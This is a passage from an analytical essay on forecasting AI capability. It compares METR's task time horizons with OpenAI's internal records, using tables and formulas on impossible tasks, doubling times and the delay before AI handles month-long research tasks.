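The result is sensitive to the rate used to convert ECI scores into time horizons, but an error in that rate is unlikely to account for most of the gap. If OpenAI's real horizon is 12 minutes, a 33-fold gap implies a converted horizon of about 6.6 hours. METR's results lead to a similar figure. The 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours, and 80% horizons in METR's original paper were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% ones, which gives an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours.

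**Differences between companies.** Naam had almost no data from Anthropic, which may be further ahead, and he criticises the company for making METR remove evidence from its assessment. But at a doubling time of 3.6 months, Anthropic's agents would have to be 18 months ahead of OpenAI's at real work to remove the gap, while the two companies' models had similar test scores.

Hong tested models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on the work of Epoch AI's own staff, and none met the standard for employees. This result is evidence of how capable the models were, but not of how fast they were improving.

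**Impossible tasks.** Some tasks that researchers hand over have no solution, or depend on information the agent cannot get. METR checks its tasks to remove such cases, while a company's records include them. They matter most at high success rates. Suppose a share q of the tasks is impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent has to succeed on 80% / (1 − q) of the possible ones:

| Share of tasks that are impossible | Required success on the rest | Effect on the measured 80% horizon | Effect on the measured 50% horizon |
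|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | Less than half as long | About a quarter shorter |
| 15% | 94% | About a fifth as long | About a third shorter |
| 20% | 100% | Falls to zero | About two-fifths shorter |

The last two columns use the average slope from METR's tasks. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, that would explain a factor of five in Naam's 33-fold gap and leave a gap of nearly sevenfold. If 19% were impossible, that could explain the entire 33-fold gap. Impossible tasks would distort a comparison at 50% success much less.

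Naam concludes that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on misleading charts. His numbers are strong evidence against treating METR's horizon as the length of task an employee can safely hand to an AI. They are weaker evidence against forecasts that rely on how much AI speeds up research, because people who can divide up the work and notice failures can get a great deal of help from agents that fail at many long tasks.

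### Whether the gap is widening

Suppose Naam's 33-fold gap stays constant. The number of doublings needed to close it is log₂(33), or just over five, so at 3.6 months each:

delay = 3.6 × log₂(33) ≈ 18 months

On METR's tasks, the new trend reaches a 50% horizon of one working month around April or May 2027. If the same gap applies at 50%, AI could do month-long tasks in real research about 18 months later, by October or November 2028. That is still earlier than August 2029, the date METR's original trend gave for METR's own tasks.

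Naam argues that the gap is growing. He reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or the extrapolation of METR's chart implied. If he is right about the underlying ability, the delay is no longer fixed. With a doubling time of D months for real work and n doublings left on METR's tasks, it becomes:

delay = D × (n + log₂(33)) − 3.6 × n

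Starting from 40 hours on METR's tasks, one working month (167 hours) is 2.1 doublings away and one working year (2,000 hours) is 5.6.

| Doubling time for real work | Size of the gap a year later | Delay for month-long tasks | Delay for year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 33-fold | 18 months | 18 months |
| 5 months | 63-fold | 28 months | 33 months |
| 7.2 months | 105-fold | 44 months | 57 months |

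If ability at real work takes twice as long to double as the measured horizon, AI does not reach month-long research tasks until around the end of 2030, and it reaches year-long tasks almost five years later than on METR's chart. The growth rate therefore matters more than whether today's gap is 33-fold or 41-fold, which shifts the forecast by only about one month.

Slow growth in the 80% horizon matters to anyone who needs agents to be reliable, but it does not show that progress on long tasks has slowed. Agents may have improved mainly on tasks they used to fail, while still failing some short ones. With a curve like the one METR fits, such progress can lower the 80% horizon. If more than a fifth of the tasks are impossible, agents can never succeed on 80% of them.

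Four months is also a short time to measure a growth rate. At METR's rate, a horizon only slightly more than doubles between June and October, so errors in either month's estimate could hide much of the growth. The tasks may also have changed. As agents improve, researchers are likely to give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. Researchers also learn which tasks agents do well, and choosing those more often would exaggerate the improvement. Repeating the measurement on a fixed sample of past tasks would separate these effects from real progress and give forecasters a growth rate for company work to compare with METR's.
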